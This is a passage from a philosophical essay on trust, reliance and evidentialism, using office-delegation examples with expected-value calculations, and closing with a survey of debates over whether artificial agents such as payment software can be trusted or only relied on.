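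Jason D'Cruz disputes Hawley's parallel definition of distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. He imagines a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers are committed to repaying their loans and doesn't rely on them to do so, yet it seems wrong to say he distrusts them. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* also argues against Hawley's account, but then suggests a way to fix it. D'Cruz's case mainly threatens the definition of distrust, and one could correct that definition without changing the definition of trust.

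### Mutual respect

Maj Tuomela and Solveig Hofmann base trust on a relationship. In what they call "rational social normative trust", the trustor believes that she and the trustee respect each other, and that this gives her a social or roughly moral right to expect him to do what she trusts him to do. She also believes he will do it intentionally for her benefit, partly out of regard for her rights, and she is comfortable depending on him. She doesn't have to believe he feels real goodwill toward her.

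This account allows for trust between colleagues who don't much like each other. Ana may find Ben tiresome and still be confident that he respects her claim on him. The trickster has no such relationship with his victim, and Kant's neighbours had no claim to his walks. Sara and Andy may respect each other as colleagues, but this doesn't entitle Andy to have Sara feed his mice.

The condition is harder to apply to the stranger, because she met the visitor only a moment ago. If ordinary politeness counts as a relationship of mutual respect, the condition excludes very little, and if it doesn't, the condition implies that the visitor can't trust her. Baier's examples of trust between opponents raise the same problem. Soldiers who show a white flag trust their enemies not to fire, and British burglars and police used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons. An unspoken commitment to a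 rule seems to explain these cases better than mutual respect does.

The account also seems too strict about motives. Suppose Ben pays the suppliers because he is proud of his tidy books, without ever thinking of Ana's rights. If she knew this, she could not have rational social normative trust in him. Margaret Urban Walker, who also explains trust by normative expectations, allows that a trustworthy person may act from pride in his role, or even from fear of a penalty, as long as he acts as he should.

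### Trust between criminals

Some philosophers object that accounts like these make trust too moral. Baier herself points out that conspiracy and exploitation, like justice, flourish when people trust one another. A gang leader may trust an accomplice to hide a murder weapon without either having a moral motive, which would be impossible if trust required one.

The complaint is especially strong against treating trustworthiness as a virtue, as Nancy Nyquist Potter does. Jones points out that two people may count on you to do incompatible things, so you have to be untrustworthy to one of them. If trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and morality could never require anyone to display a vice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Potter could reply that in such a case you disappoint one person's trust without being untrustworthy, or are untrustworthy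 only in that relationship.

Hawley avoids the complaint about motives by separating commitments from morality. The accomplice has taken on a commitment, which need not be a moral one, and the gang leader relies on him to meet it. On her account, he is trustworthy in this matter if he does what he is committed to do, whatever his reason. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) also favours a commitment account of political trust over a moral one, and accepts that this makes trust depend on public norms that people can dispute.

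Hawley's answer allows the gang leader to trust his accomplice, but it doesn't show that the leader can fairly complain if the accomplice goes to the police. Jones thinks that trust has its own non-moral standards, by which the accomplice is a bad partner even though he has done the right thing. Dormandy mentions another possibility, that trust carries moral norms which stronger moral reasons can outweigh. On that view, the accomplice owed the gang leader something but was right to go to the police.

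It seems more plausible that a promise to conceal a murder gives nobody a moral claim. If so, a non-moral commitment can explain why the gang leader feels betrayed without showing that anyone has wronged him. Ana and Ben don't have this problem, because paying suppliers isn't immoral. But a trustor who claims that a broken commitment wronged her has to show that it was binding, and whether it was will often be a moral question.

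### Prediction and standing to complain

Someone's obligation or commitment to do something might justify a trustor in predicting that he will do it. It might also give the trustor standing to complain if he doesn't. It can do either one without the other.

In one version of O'Neil's story about the mice, Andy can predict that Sara will feed them but has little standing to complain if she doesn't. Sara tells him that she plans to feed them and is very unlikely to change her mind, but she reserves the right to do so. Andy can reasonably go to his conference. If Sara hates feeling bound by promises, she may even be more likely to turn up than if she had promised. But if something comes up and she warns him in time, he can't complain that she didn't feed them herself.

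Ana's colleague Daniel is the reverse case. He sincerely promises to pay the invoices, but he properly finished only seven of the ten other monthly jobs he promised to do. He is honest and fond of Ana, but he loses track of things. The rule of succession puts his chance of success at 8/12, or about 0.67, far below the 0.9375 that Ana needs. If she gives him the job, with the same gain and loss as for Ben, the firm can expect to lose about 173 euros a month, and still about 28 euros if she reads through his list before the money leaves the bank.

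If Daniel forgets the invoices, Ana is entitled to complain, because he accepted the task, knew she was counting on him, and had no excuse. But her right to complain doesn't make it more sensible to give him the job, and complaining won't get the suppliers paid on time. So a normative ground alone may not be enough to justify delegating.

It is less clear whether Ana could still trust Daniel. Dormandy describes philosophers who think normative expectations are enough for trust, and tests the idea with an extreme case. You are hanging from a cliff, and only your bitterest enemy can pull you up. You think she will probably let you fall, but you hope she will respond to what you may rightly expect of her. Dormandy leaves open whether this is trust. On Hieronymi's account, it isn't full trust, because you don't believe she will save you. Even if it is trust, you rely on her because no one else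 can help you, whereas Ana can give the invoices to Ben.

If Ana turns Daniel down because of his record, she distrusts him on Hawley's definition, since she believes he is committed and won't rely on him to meet the commitment. Her distrust may hurt him in a way that her thinking he was too busy wouldn't. If a director orders her to give him the job anyway and he forgets it, she can complain that he broke his promise but not that he betrayed her trust, because, as O'Neil points out, someone accused of betrayal can always reply that there was no trust to betray.

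Obligations and commitments still bear on the decision to delegate. If Daniel had to repay the firm for anything he lost, L would be smaller, as it would be with insurance. A promise can also be evidence. In what Paul Faulkner calls affective trust, the trustor thinks that the trustee ought to be dependable and will be for that reason. She therefore needs some reason to think that he does what he ought. Ben's four years of careful work and the overpayment he once reported give her one. Daniel made the same promise before each of the ten jobs, so his record already shows how reliably he keeps it.

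## Trust that goes beyond the evidence

Daniel's record counts against trusting him with the invoices, but Ana may feel she has reasons to trust him anyway. He is her friend, it would hurt him to learn that she had counted his failures, and he might take more care if she showed confidence in him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLeod calls the rationality of trust "truth-directed" if it depends on evidence that the trustee is trustworthy, and "end-directed" if it depends on what trusting achieves. An emergency room patient may know nothing about the doctors, for example, but trusting them keeps him calm when he can do little to help himself. Philosophers disagree about whether ends like this can justify trust.

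### Trusting people in order to change them

Victoria McGeer describes parents who lend their teenagers the house or the family car. The parents think the teenagers may well abuse their trust but hope that being trusted will eventually make them more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, a term that goes back to H. J. N. Horsburgh's article *The Ethics of Trust* (1960). Horsburgh thought distrust discourages people so much that we have a general duty to trust them, though other considerations can outweigh that duty.

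Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, takes a more dramatic case from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Bishop Myriel gives a bed for the night to Jean Valjean, a newly released convict, who steals the bishop's silver. When the police bring Valjean back, Myriel denies there was any theft, gives him the candlesticks as well, and tells him not to forget his promise to become an honest man. Valjean has made no such promise, so Myriel is trusting him both to make it and to keep it, with almost no evidence that he will do either.

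The parents' reasoning can be sound even if lending the car tonight is a bad bet. Suppose, using invented figures, that lending it saves them a drive worth 20 euros, that an accident would cost them 200 euros, and that their son has a 0.85 chance of bringing the car back undamaged. Then they can expect to lose 0.15 × 200 − 0.85 × 20 = 13 euros. But suppose that lending it also adds 0.05 to the chance that he grows into a responsible adult, which they value at 1,000 euros. That is worth 50 euros to them, more than the 13 they expect to lose, so they should lend him the car, although his chance of bringing it back undamaged tonight is still 0.85.

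On Hieronymi's view, the 50 euros is therefore a reason to hand over the keys but not a reason to trust him. McGeer disagrees with her about what the parents' attitude amounts to. McGeer thinks trust is more substantial when the available evidence doesn't support it, because the trustor is then hoping for something from the trustee. This hope can have a "galvanizing effect" on how the trustee sees himself. Hieronymi expects people to complain if others trust them without being confident in them, but McGeer thinks they may respond well.

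McGeer, however, argues that a trustor has reason to think the trustee will do what she hopes for if her hope is likely to lead him to do it. Her argument doesn't rely on the trust being useful. For example, the son might drive more carefully tonight because his parents have shown faith in him. If that raised his chance of a safe return from 0.85 to 0.92, lending him the car would be worthwhile for tonight alone. So this kind of trust is truth-directed after all, if the parents have good reason to expect him to respond this way.

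### How trust can create its own evidence

In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), Philip Pettit explained that people might respond in this way because they want to be well thought of. Suppose Ana gives Emil, a new clerk, the invoices in front of the whole office and says she won't need to see his list. Emil and the others conclude that she thinks well of him. He enjoys her good opinion and knows he will lose it if the suppliers go unpaid, so he has a new reason to pay them. Ana can foresee this, which gives her a reason to expect that he will pay.

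Let b be the chance that Emil would do the job properly without this incentive. Let r be the chance that, if he otherwise wouldn't, the wish to keep her good opinion would make him do it. His overall chance of success is then

p = b + (1 − b)r.

If b is 0.80 and r is 0.75, p is 0.95, which is above the 0.9375 that Ana needs by Coleman's rule. If she gives him the job but lets him see that she expects him to fail, p stays at 0.80, which is below that threshold. So whichever attitude she showed him, confidence or doubt, would be justified.

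The mechanism needs several conditions:

- Emil must know that Ana is relying on him.
- He must take her reliance as a sign that she thinks well of him. It is no such sign if he knows that everyone else is on holiday.
- He must care about her opinion, or that of the people watching, more than he cares about whatever he could gain by failing her.
- Failure must put that opinion at risk. If nobody could ever discover a theft, he could steal the money and keep everyone's esteem, unless he also wants to deserve it.
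- He must be able to do the job if he tries.

The fourth condition often fails online, where people can abandon a name once it gets a bad reputation. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, considers two reasons to expect people to respond to trust, their trustworthiness and their desire for esteem. He doubts that either can support confidence between people whose only contact is through the Internet.

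Daniel fails the last condition. He already wants Ana to think well of him, but he forgets things. His colleagues were presumably also relying on him for the ten earlier jobs he promised to do, so his record already includes whatever good their trust did. Ana would be counting the same effect twice if she raised her estimate because she planned to trust him.

Ana's own motives raise a further difficulty. McLeod reports an objection by Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend that you can't trust someone while consciously using his need for esteem to get what you want from him. Faulkner (2014), in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, illustrates a similar problem with the essayist Montaigne, who gave a servant full charge of his purse without supervision. Montaigne thought that such reckless trust would oblige the man to be honest unless he was a devil. Faulkner points out that the obligation would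 vanish if Montaigne trusted him only to make him behave, because the servant would then see that his master thought him dishonest and was trying to manage him. Faulkner takes from the political theorist Jon Elster the idea that trustworthiness is a by-product, which people can't produce by actions aimed only at producing it.

This objection rules out faking a good opinion of the trustee, but not holding one partly because of how he will respond. Ana could tell Emil, "I know you'd hate to let me down," and he might take it as a compliment, but she couldn't tell him that she thinks he's a thief whose vanity will keep him honest. Pettit's mechanism can therefore support open and sincere trust only if the trustor really thinks well of the trustee, at least in believing that he will respond to her confidence.

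### Standing by an accused friend

None of this helps when the trustee has already acted. McGeer's main example comes from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, in which a rumour spreads that the doctor Lydgate has taken a bribe. Two of Dorothea's friends want to wait for evidence that would clear him, but she refuses because she thinks a friend should believe in his innocence even if nobody else does. Her trust may encourage Lydgate, but it can't change whether he took the money. The philosopher D. O. Thomas thought we ought to trust friends simply because they are our friends, and Dorothea seems to agree.

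She may also have better evidence than the town. Suppose the rumour is ten times as likely to arise if Lydgate took a bribe as if he didn't. A stranger who thinks that one doctor in five would take such a bribe starts with odds of 1 to 4 that Lydgate is guilty. The rumour raises them to 10 to 4, a probability of about 0.71. Dorothea knows Lydgate well and would have put the chance at one in fifty. She starts with odds of 1 to 49, and the rumour raises them to 10 to 49, a probability of about 0.17. She can reasonably think he is innocent without ignoring any evidence, while the stranger reasonably thinks he is guilty.

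The case is difficult when everything Dorothea knows, including what she knows about his character, makes his guilt more likely than not. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner (2020) observes that films often have us imagine someone who trusts a friend in this situation. He argues that this should be impossible if trust required belief, since the evidence doesn't allow her to believe in her friend's innocence. Yet he agrees with Hieronymi that an accused friend is asking for belief.

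Faulkner proposes instead that trust rests on a presumption. In his example, a husband going through a messy divorce has arranged to meet his wife for a drink after work. She has often let him down, and he has no confidence that she will come, but he decides to trust her and waits. Faulkner explains the decision with the philosopher Michael Bratman's notion of acceptance, which means reasoning and acting as if something were true without necessarily believing it.

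The husband's decision commits him to accepting several things in turn. When he sets out, he accepts that his wife will see he is depending on her and will treat this as a reason to come. While he waits, he accepts that she will come for this reason unless something prevents her. If she arrives, he accepts that she came at least partly because he was depending on her. He isn't trusting her if he thinks she stopped by only because the bar is on her way home.

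According to Faulkner, the husband's reason for accepting all this comes from a norm of trust, by which people should presume, other things being equal, that those they depend on will respond to their dependence. He supports the norm with Richard Holton's case of a shopkeeper who learns that her new employee has a conviction for petty theft and must decide whether to put him on the till. If she trains a camera on the till, he may understand why and still resent it. Faulkner takes the employee's resentment to show that people sometimes ought to trust, though he doesn't think the shopkeeper would be irrational to install the camera. In his view, the norm expresses a way of valuing other people that goes beyond pursuing one's own ends efficiently.

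Faulkner limits such trust, since a husband who believed his wife wouldn't come might be waiting only to make a point. But Faulkner also describes the husband as setting aside his belief that she will "in all likelihood" not come. It is hard to see why he could trust her while believing she almost certainly won't come, but not while believing she won't. If he thinks she has a one-in-twenty chance of coming, it seems more natural to say he is being generous to her, or keeping his side of the arrangement, than that he trusts her to be there.

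The presumption is harder to defend in the case of the accused friend, because it is supposed to lead to a belief. In Faulkner's account, Dorothea's optimism about Lydgate leads her to presume that he is telling the truth, and so to believe him. Her belief is justified if he knows that he is innocent and sincerely assures her of it. If he is lying, it is reasonable but not justified. But her optimism would be the same in both situations, so it can't help her tell which one she is in. Once she has seen strong evidence that he is lying, it isn't clear why optimism should make it reasonable to believe him.

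### Simpson's case for following the evidence

Simpson asks why trust is valuable. He doubts that trust is a single attitude with one definition. Business rivals who conspire to fix prices may trust one another out of cold calculation, while a two-year-old trusts her father to make breakfast because he loves her. Arguing over whether Myriel "really" trusts Valjean may therefore settle only how to use the word "trust". Simpson thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of trust matter and which reasons they should respond to.

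Trust has instrumental value because people can do far more by relying on others than they can alone. Simpson calls it an "agency multiplier", by analogy with the artillery that makes an infantry unit several times more effective. Trust also often takes fewer resources and is more stable than threats, which someone has to enforce, or deceit, which fails once the victim sees through it. But trust multiplies what people can do only if they trust the right people. Otherwise they lose what they give to cheats or miss the chance to work with honest people. So the instrumental value of trust gives us a reason to trust well, which requires evidence about who is trustworthy.

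Simpson cites many surveys in which people who say that most others can be trusted also report better health and greater happiness. These correlations alone don't show that trust causes the benefits, since people with honest neighbours may both trust more and live better. He also cites a study finding that too much trust lowers a person's income, as one would expect if the benefit came from trusting the right people.

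Trust also has interpersonal value. To trust someone is to treat her as a person who can freely keep her commitments, rather than as a tool to be controlled by threats or manipulation. Withholding trust can therefore be an insult. If you ask a passer-by the way to the station, thank her, and then ask the woman next to her the same question, the first will probably feel slighted. Between friends, trust is part of the relationship itself. Simpson argues that an egoist, who cares about others only when it benefits her, could appreciate all the practical uses of trust and still miss this part of its value.

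Cohen (2023), in *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust*, argues more directly that we have a moral reason to trust, because trust is good apart from any benefit it brings. But even if trust is good in itself, this doesn't help Ana decide which colleagues to trust, since it applies to all of them equally.

Simpson accepts that the two kinds of value can conflict. For Dorothea, the friendship favours trust and the risk of being wrong counts against it. Conversely, a client whose financial adviser once cheated him may keep taking the adviser's word because the deals are so good, although the adviser no longer deserves the respect that trust expresses.

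Simpson argues that trust which follows the evidence has an interpersonal value of its own and is normally what people want from those who trust them. He rejects the view that people should follow the evidence when results matter and go beyond it when relationships do. Ben would probably rather have Ana trust him because he has been careful for four years than because she thinks trusting colleagues is a kindness. If she would trust anyone who held his job, her trust depends little on what he is like.

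Simpson's thesis is that trust is "normally" constrained by the evidence, and he makes three claims in support of it:

1. The function of our practices of trust and distrust is to help us trust trustworthy people, partly by encouraging people to be trustworthy.
2. Because these practices persist, it is rational to begin by trusting someone who invites trust, and to stop if evidence against them appears.
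3. How often people can reasonably keep this starting assumption depends on how firmly their society upholds norms of trustworthiness.

Even under the second claim, trust needs some evidence. The fact that strangers in a town usually give honest directions is evidence that the next one will, even if the visitor has never thought about it. In a town where guides routinely cheat tourists, he should start with more caution.

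"Normally" allows for exceptions. Simpson calls Myriel's trust admirable but beyond what anyone could expect of him. Simpson suggests that the main exception arises when people have to repair trust after a betrayal. This makes sense because the betrayal is strong evidence against the person who committed it, and he can't build a better record if nobody relies on him again.

### Three kinds of reason

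Whether these cases count against Simpson's thesis depends on what the reasons in them support. A reason for Ana to trust Emil must support the belief that he will pay the suppliers because he is trustworthy. A reason to act as if she trusted him supports actions such as handing over the invoices and not asking to see his list. A reason to bring herself to trust him supports steps that would lead her to trust him later. She could give him a few small invoices first, which might produce good evidence. She could also think only about his good days, which might make her trust him without justifying her trust.

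The teenager's future character is a reason for the parents to act as if they trusted him. It may also be a reason to bring themselves to trust him, since they will learn something each time he takes the car. This case doesn't count against evidentialism, Simpson's name for his thesis. Emil's case doesn't either, because his wish for Ana's good opinion is evidence about what he will do. His case is unusual because Ana's conduct determines which evidence she will have. She may have a practical reason to show confidence rather than doubt, but whichever she shows, her belief about Emil should follow the evidence.

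The shopkeeper has a good reason to put the former thief on the till without a camera. If every employer refused him, he could never return to ordinary working life. She can also try not to dwell on his past or to treat every missing coin as proof against him. Faulkner would call this trust, whereas on Hieronymi's account it is closer to entrusting. The same goes for the husband waiting in the bar and for Myriel. In a broad sense of the word, all three trust beyond the evidence, and they may be right to do so. This refutes the claim that trust must always follow the evidence, but not Simpson's weaker claim that it normally should.

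The accused friend remains a problem because he asks to be believed. Loyalty gives Dorothea reasons to hear Lydgate out, look for other explanations and defend him against gossip, and it may give her a reason to want to believe him. But if everything she knows still points to his guilt, her loyalty does not make his innocence any more likely. She can stand by him without believing him, although he may reasonably feel let down. The case shows that following the evidence can damage a friendship, but it does not show that friendship makes it rational to ignore the evidence.

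Loyalty is a better reason to trust someone when the evidence is close. Suppose Dorothea thinks it slightly more likely than not that Lydgate took the bribe. She could suspend judgment or keep believing in him until she learns more, and it isn't obvious that the evidence alone determines how much proof of guilt she should demand before giving up on a friend. If friendship may affect that standard, this is a real but small exception to evidentialism, because it disappears as the proof accumulates. Rebuilding trust after a betrayal may be another exception, at least for people who want to restore the relationship as well as find out whether they can safely rely on the other person again.

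Daniel's record isn't a close case, and he hasn't betrayed anyone. If Ana wants to help him, she can remind him of his deadlines or give him a job in which a lapse would do little harm. She might also take a larger risk on him with her own money, as Myriel did with his silver. But the invoices are the firm's, and her friendship with Daniel doesn't entitle her to be generous at the firm's expense.

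## Whether artificial agents can be trusted or only relied on

Little of what made Daniel a hard case for Ana seems to apply to the software. It isn't her friend, and it won't be hurt if she gives the invoices to someone else. If it writes "I'll pay these by Friday", it isn't clear that anyone has promised anything. She can still consider its record and the cost of its mistakes, but she would also consider these before relying on the delivery van. Many philosophers conclude that she can rely on the software but can't trust it. They argue roughly as follows:

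1. It makes sense to trust someone or something with a task only if it can have motives such as goodwill toward the trustor, or can have obligations or commitments.
2. Artificial agents have no such motives, obligations or commitments.
3. Therefore it makes no sense to trust an artificial agent, although people can rely on one.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out a similar argument in order to resist it. They point out that the argument treats the question of whether to trust AI systems as meaningless, which is different from calling the systems untrustworthy. It makes sense to ask whether you should trust a man who wants to hurt you, even though he is untrustworthy, but on the sceptical view, asking this about software is like asking what colour a number is. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group behind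 the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI", called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

The sceptic can also accept that people trust software. Someone who believes that a chatbot cares about her may trust it completely, just as Andy could trust Sara because he wrongly thought she had to feed his mice. The sceptic claims that trust in software always rests on a mistake of this kind.

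### Ryan on goodwill and responsibility

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends the sceptical argument by examining three kinds of accounts of trust. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction, affective accounts add goodwill, and normative accounts add what the trustee ought to do. The table lists the components of trust on each account, with Ryan's verdict on AI in the last column.

| Component | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI meet it? |
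|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the trustee will do the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that the trustee is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what the trustee does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motive | None required | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

Ryan thinks AI can, in principle, satisfy the first three components of trust. People once lacked confidence in trains and telephones, and chess programs that used to play badly now play very well. Passengers in a driverless car are vulnerable to what it does. But AI has no emotions, so it can't feel goodwill toward anyone. It also can't meet the normative condition, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.

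AI therefore meets every condition of the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust, because it ignores why the trustee acts. Williamson made much the same complaint about calculative trust, and cases such as Kant's walk support it. But the argument gives someone who accepts Gambetta's definition of trust as a level of probability no new reason to give it up.

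Ryan restricts his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because he regarded more general AI as speculative. The software in Ana's office has a wider range, since it reads letters, decides which suppliers to question and drafts replies. But a system could do every job in the office without caring about anyone there. Anyone answering Ryan would have to show that more general systems also have motives or responsibilities.

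### Buechner on software without a self

Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, starts from a weakness in purely statistical accounts of trust. Suppose Jack has done a task every time Jill asked. If this is all she knows, Buechner thinks she shouldn't trust him to do it again, since he may have done it only because he felt like it and may not feel like it tomorrow. Buechner concludes that Jill should trust Jack only if he is also responsible for the task and knows that he is. This argument understates the value of a perfect record, which gives Jill a good reason to predict that Jack will do the task again. But she could predict this more reliably if she also knew why he had done it before.

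In Buechner's view, only someone with a self can know that a responsibility is their own. He illustrates this with a story by the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper sees a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and wonders whose bag is leaking. The shopper can hear many accurate descriptions of the culprit without stopping to fix the bag, until he realises that he himself is the culprit.

Buechner argues that an artificial agent can never take this last step. Let D be a description that fits only one agent. The agent may know that D has to pay the invoices, but it can't know that it is D. Adding "me = D" to its data doesn't help, because the agent doesn't understand "me". Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Buechner holds that understanding "I" and "me" requires direct acquaintance with one's own self. He also claims that nobody could program a self, or even a simulation of one.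 On his view, language models can use "I" in a sentence without understanding it.

He warns that a bug could make agent A mistake its own reasoning about a task for agent B's, infer that B should do the task, and do nothing. In Ana's office, two copies of the payment software might read the same log, each assign an open invoice to the other, and leave it unpaid.

Ana should test for this failure, but a program can avoid it without having a self. If each copy pays whatever arrives in its own queue, neither needs to know which copy it is. A smoke alarm likewise goes off without thinking that the smoke is near *it*. Buechner accepts that programmers could write instructions to get around the problem, but he doubts that they could anticipate every situation. His doubt is about how well software handles unfamiliar cases, and evidence could reduce it.

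His more radical claim, that no program could have a self, is harder to assess because the argument depends on disputed views about consciousness and he leaves the full version for a separate book. Earlier in the article, he calls the question of whether digital agents can have minds "currently irresolvable", which is hard to reconcile with his confidence here.

### Trusting ropes and the ground

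Other philosophers deny that trust requires a trustee with motives or commitments. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a form of trust that people can have in a rope, a calendar or the ground. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without considering whether it will fail. You trust a pavement in this way when you walk along it thinking about other things. But if you test each step in a muddy field full of gopher holes, you don't trust the mud, even when you put your whole weight on it. A moment's doubt doesn't end this kind of trust, as long as you remain generally disposed not to question the thing.

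Nguyen accepts that the possibility of betrayal is a mark of trust, and he argues that objects can betray us in a sense. Survivors of earthquakes write that they no longer trust the ground, and people say that their memory or their shaking hands betrayed them. He explains that we use the unquestioning attitude to make other things part of our own agency. Someone who follows her online calendar without question uses it much as she uses her memory, so when it fails, she feels as if part of herself had failed. Nguyen doesn't think a rope deserves moral criticism, but he regards trust in people and trust in objects as two kinds of the same thing.

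The philosopher Sanford Goldberg would say that if your phone fails, you really feel betrayed by the company that made it. Nguyen replies, first, that engineers often can't understand or control what their machine-learning systems do. Second, a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after years of use, not what its manufacturer intended. The second reply seems right, and it applies to Ana too. She could completely trust the software's vendor and still wonder whether the software can read one supplier's handwritten invoices.

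So people can have an attitude to software that goes beyond mere reliance without attributing motives to it. Nguyen offers this as an addition to the accounts of trust between people. A sceptic could therefore accept it and restrict the first premise to trust between people.

We can't tell whether trust is justified from the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes, just as we can't tell from a lack of supervision. Whatever led Ana to stop questioning the software, she will probably be slow to notice if it starts making mistakes.

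### Which concept would serve people best

Viehoff, in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, approaches the first premise differently, by asking which concept of trust it would be best for people to use, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. He compares concepts that apply only to full agents with concepts that also cover objects. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain cooperation, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and account for distrust. Viehoff finds neither kind clearly better, provided that everyone knows which concept they are using.

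The feelings that follow a failure seem to favour the narrow concepts, since only an agent can betray someone. Viehoff replies that much ordinary trust doesn't lead to feelings of betrayal when it fails. If a student misses an online meeting that his teacher trusted him to attend, the teacher is only slightly annoyed. Viehoff suggests that failures of trust instead have surprise in common, because a reasonable expectation is suddenly reversed. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels this surprise too. But Kant's neighbours would also have been surprised if he had slept in, so surprise can't replace the normative expectation that distinguishes a broken promise from their case.

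Viehoff makes a more original argument about distrust. If software isn't the kind of thing people can trust, they can't distrust it either. They can only decide not to rely on it, yet they often have little choice about using systems that large companies built for their own purposes. Viehoff thinks these people need a way to express suspicion and anger toward the technology, and that this may matter more than the risk that talk of trust will make others gullible. Public distrust of a product might also push its designers to improve it, much as the parents in McGeer's example hope that trust will make their teenagers more responsible.

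Ana can say a good deal without the wider concept. She can distrust the software's vendor, which, unlike the software, can respond to her anger. If the firm makes her use the software, she can say that she relies on it but checks every payment. These options don't cover everything she might want to say, since she may think the vendor is honest and careful but still suspect that a forged letter will fool the software. She can express that briefly and with some force by saying "I distrust it." Viehoff's point is therefore mainly about the effects of a word, which he admits are hard to predict.

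He has some sympathy for a compromise from Nickel's work on AI in medicine. On this account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system if she gives it discretion over something valuable because she thinks it will serve its purpose and ought to. If it fails, she blames its designer. This fits Ana's case well, because she would be giving the software discretion over doubtful invoices. But as Viehoff notes, if the designer is the one who let her down, she seems to have been trusting the designer.

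Alessio Tacca sees a similar trade-off in three alternatives to the narrow accounts. The alternatives fit everyday speech and current policy debates better, but critics say they leave out the ethical core of trust. Tacca considers the question still open.

### Obligations that come from a function

The second premise denies that artificial agents have any obligations. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp disagree, as Donati (2024) explains in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*. They argue that an artefact's function determines what it ought to do. Some of these obligations come from what its designer intended, and others from the reliable performance that keeps it useful. On their view, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what its functions require. One system can be more trustworthy than another by meeting more of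 its obligations or by being more strongly disposed to meet them.

This account helps explain why different systems need different properties to be trustworthy. Official lists of what makes AI trustworthy tend to include safety, fairness and transparency without saying why they belong there. On Simion and Kelp's account, a system that assesses mortgage applications should be able to explain its decisions, because applicants need to know why the bank turned them down. A diagnostic system may not need to explain its decisions if patients couldn't follow the explanation.

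On this account, there is also a clear sense in which the software ought to hold a payment if the new bank details look forged. If it sends the money, it has malfunctioned, whatever Ana had predicted. But its functions may conflict. Suppose the designers meant it to hold every doubtful payment, but firms find it useful mainly because it clears their inboxes quickly. When a doubtful letter arrives, the norm based on the designers' intention counts against paying, while the norm based on the software's usefulness to firms counts in favour. Neither norm is guaranteed to match what Ana needs.

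The word "obligation" is also a problem. The delivery van ought to start in the morning, in the sense that starting is part of its function, but it doesn't owe this to Ana. If the software's obligations are of the same kind, she can call it defective when it fails, but she can't complain that it wronged her. Simion and Kelp may be content with this, since they want an account of trustworthiness that doesn't depend on human traits. But sceptics deny that software can owe anyone anything, and the argument from functions shows at most that it can work as it should.

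### Whether language models have motives or commitments

Sceptics' opponents often accept the second premise without much argument. Zanotti and colleagues, for example, assume that current AI systems have no motives, will or moral obligations. They treat "full ethical agents", the philosopher James Moor's term for agents with consciousness, intentions and free will, as a conjecture about the future. But an agent built on a language model can state a plan, keep a list of what it has said it will do, and give reasons for paying one supplier and not another. The premise therefore deserves a closer look, since it could be false about motives even if it is true about commitments.

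If the software keeps searching the firm's files until it finds a missing order, it has a goal, at least in a weak sense. Zanotti and colleagues mention Georg Starke and others, who think that trustworthiness requires intentions but define intentions weakly enough for artificial systems to have them. This may be a reasonable way to describe the software's behavior, but intentions in this sense don't include the motive that affective accounts require, because software can aim to pay suppliers without any goodwill toward Ana.

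Commitments are a harder case, because Hawley allows them to be implicit, trivial or part of a role. Suppose the software writes to Ana, "I'll hold this payment until you confirm the new account," and she reads the message and goes home. If Ben had written it, he would have made a commitment. But language models learn to produce such sentences from text written by people who make promises, so the sentence alone is weak evidence of what the software will do.

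Ana could test whether the software holds payments after sending such messages, even when a supplier writes again to demand the money. If it does, its messages are good evidence of what it will do, but this wouldn't show that it is bound by them. Someone who breaks a commitment can recognise that he has wronged another person and try to make up for it. The software can produce an apology, but whether it could recognise a wrong depends on unsettled questions about machine minds. The second premise therefore remains plausible, though unproven, for commitments that would give Ana a complaint against the software.

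### Software that stands in for people

Buechner and Herman Tavani developed a model of trust that tries to avoid these questions about minds. In Ana and Ben's case, its conditions are as follows:

- Ana has a normative expectation that Ben will pay the invoices.
- Ben is responsible for paying them.
- Ana is disposed to expect, in the same normative sense, that he will do this responsibly.
- Her expectation could turn out to be mistaken.
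- Once these conditions hold, she develops a disposition to trust him.

Because its last condition uses the word "trust", the model is better as a description of how trust arises than as a definition of it. Buechner later added that a trustor must meet the same conditions toward herself. A reviewer objected that someone unfit to drive may trust a friend to drive but not trust herself. Buechner replied that this person still trusts her own judgment that she shouldn't drive.

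Software poses a problem for the condition about responsibility. To solve this, Buechner and Tavani use Margaret Urban Walker's idea of diffuse, default trust. Default trust is the unreflective confidence people have in familiar settings that others will behave as they should. It is diffuse when it isn't directed at anyone in particular. For example, someone who posts a parcel expects the postal service to deliver it, and will blame the service if it fails, even without knowing who handled the parcel.

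In a setting like this, an artificial agent can stand in for a human employee. Suppose a supplier's software tells Ana she will get a corrected invoice by Thursday. She can hold the supplier to that as if a clerk had written to her, and she doesn't need to know whether the software understands "I".

Buechner warns that an artificial agent isn't always a suitable stand-in, and that it is irrational to trust one when it isn't. He also thinks people should not trust one in situations that involve moral luck, where how much someone is to blame seems to depend on chance. For example, two clerks might be equally careless about checking bank details, but only one happens to send money to a thief. Buechner thinks such problems can't arise for an agent with no first-person point of view.

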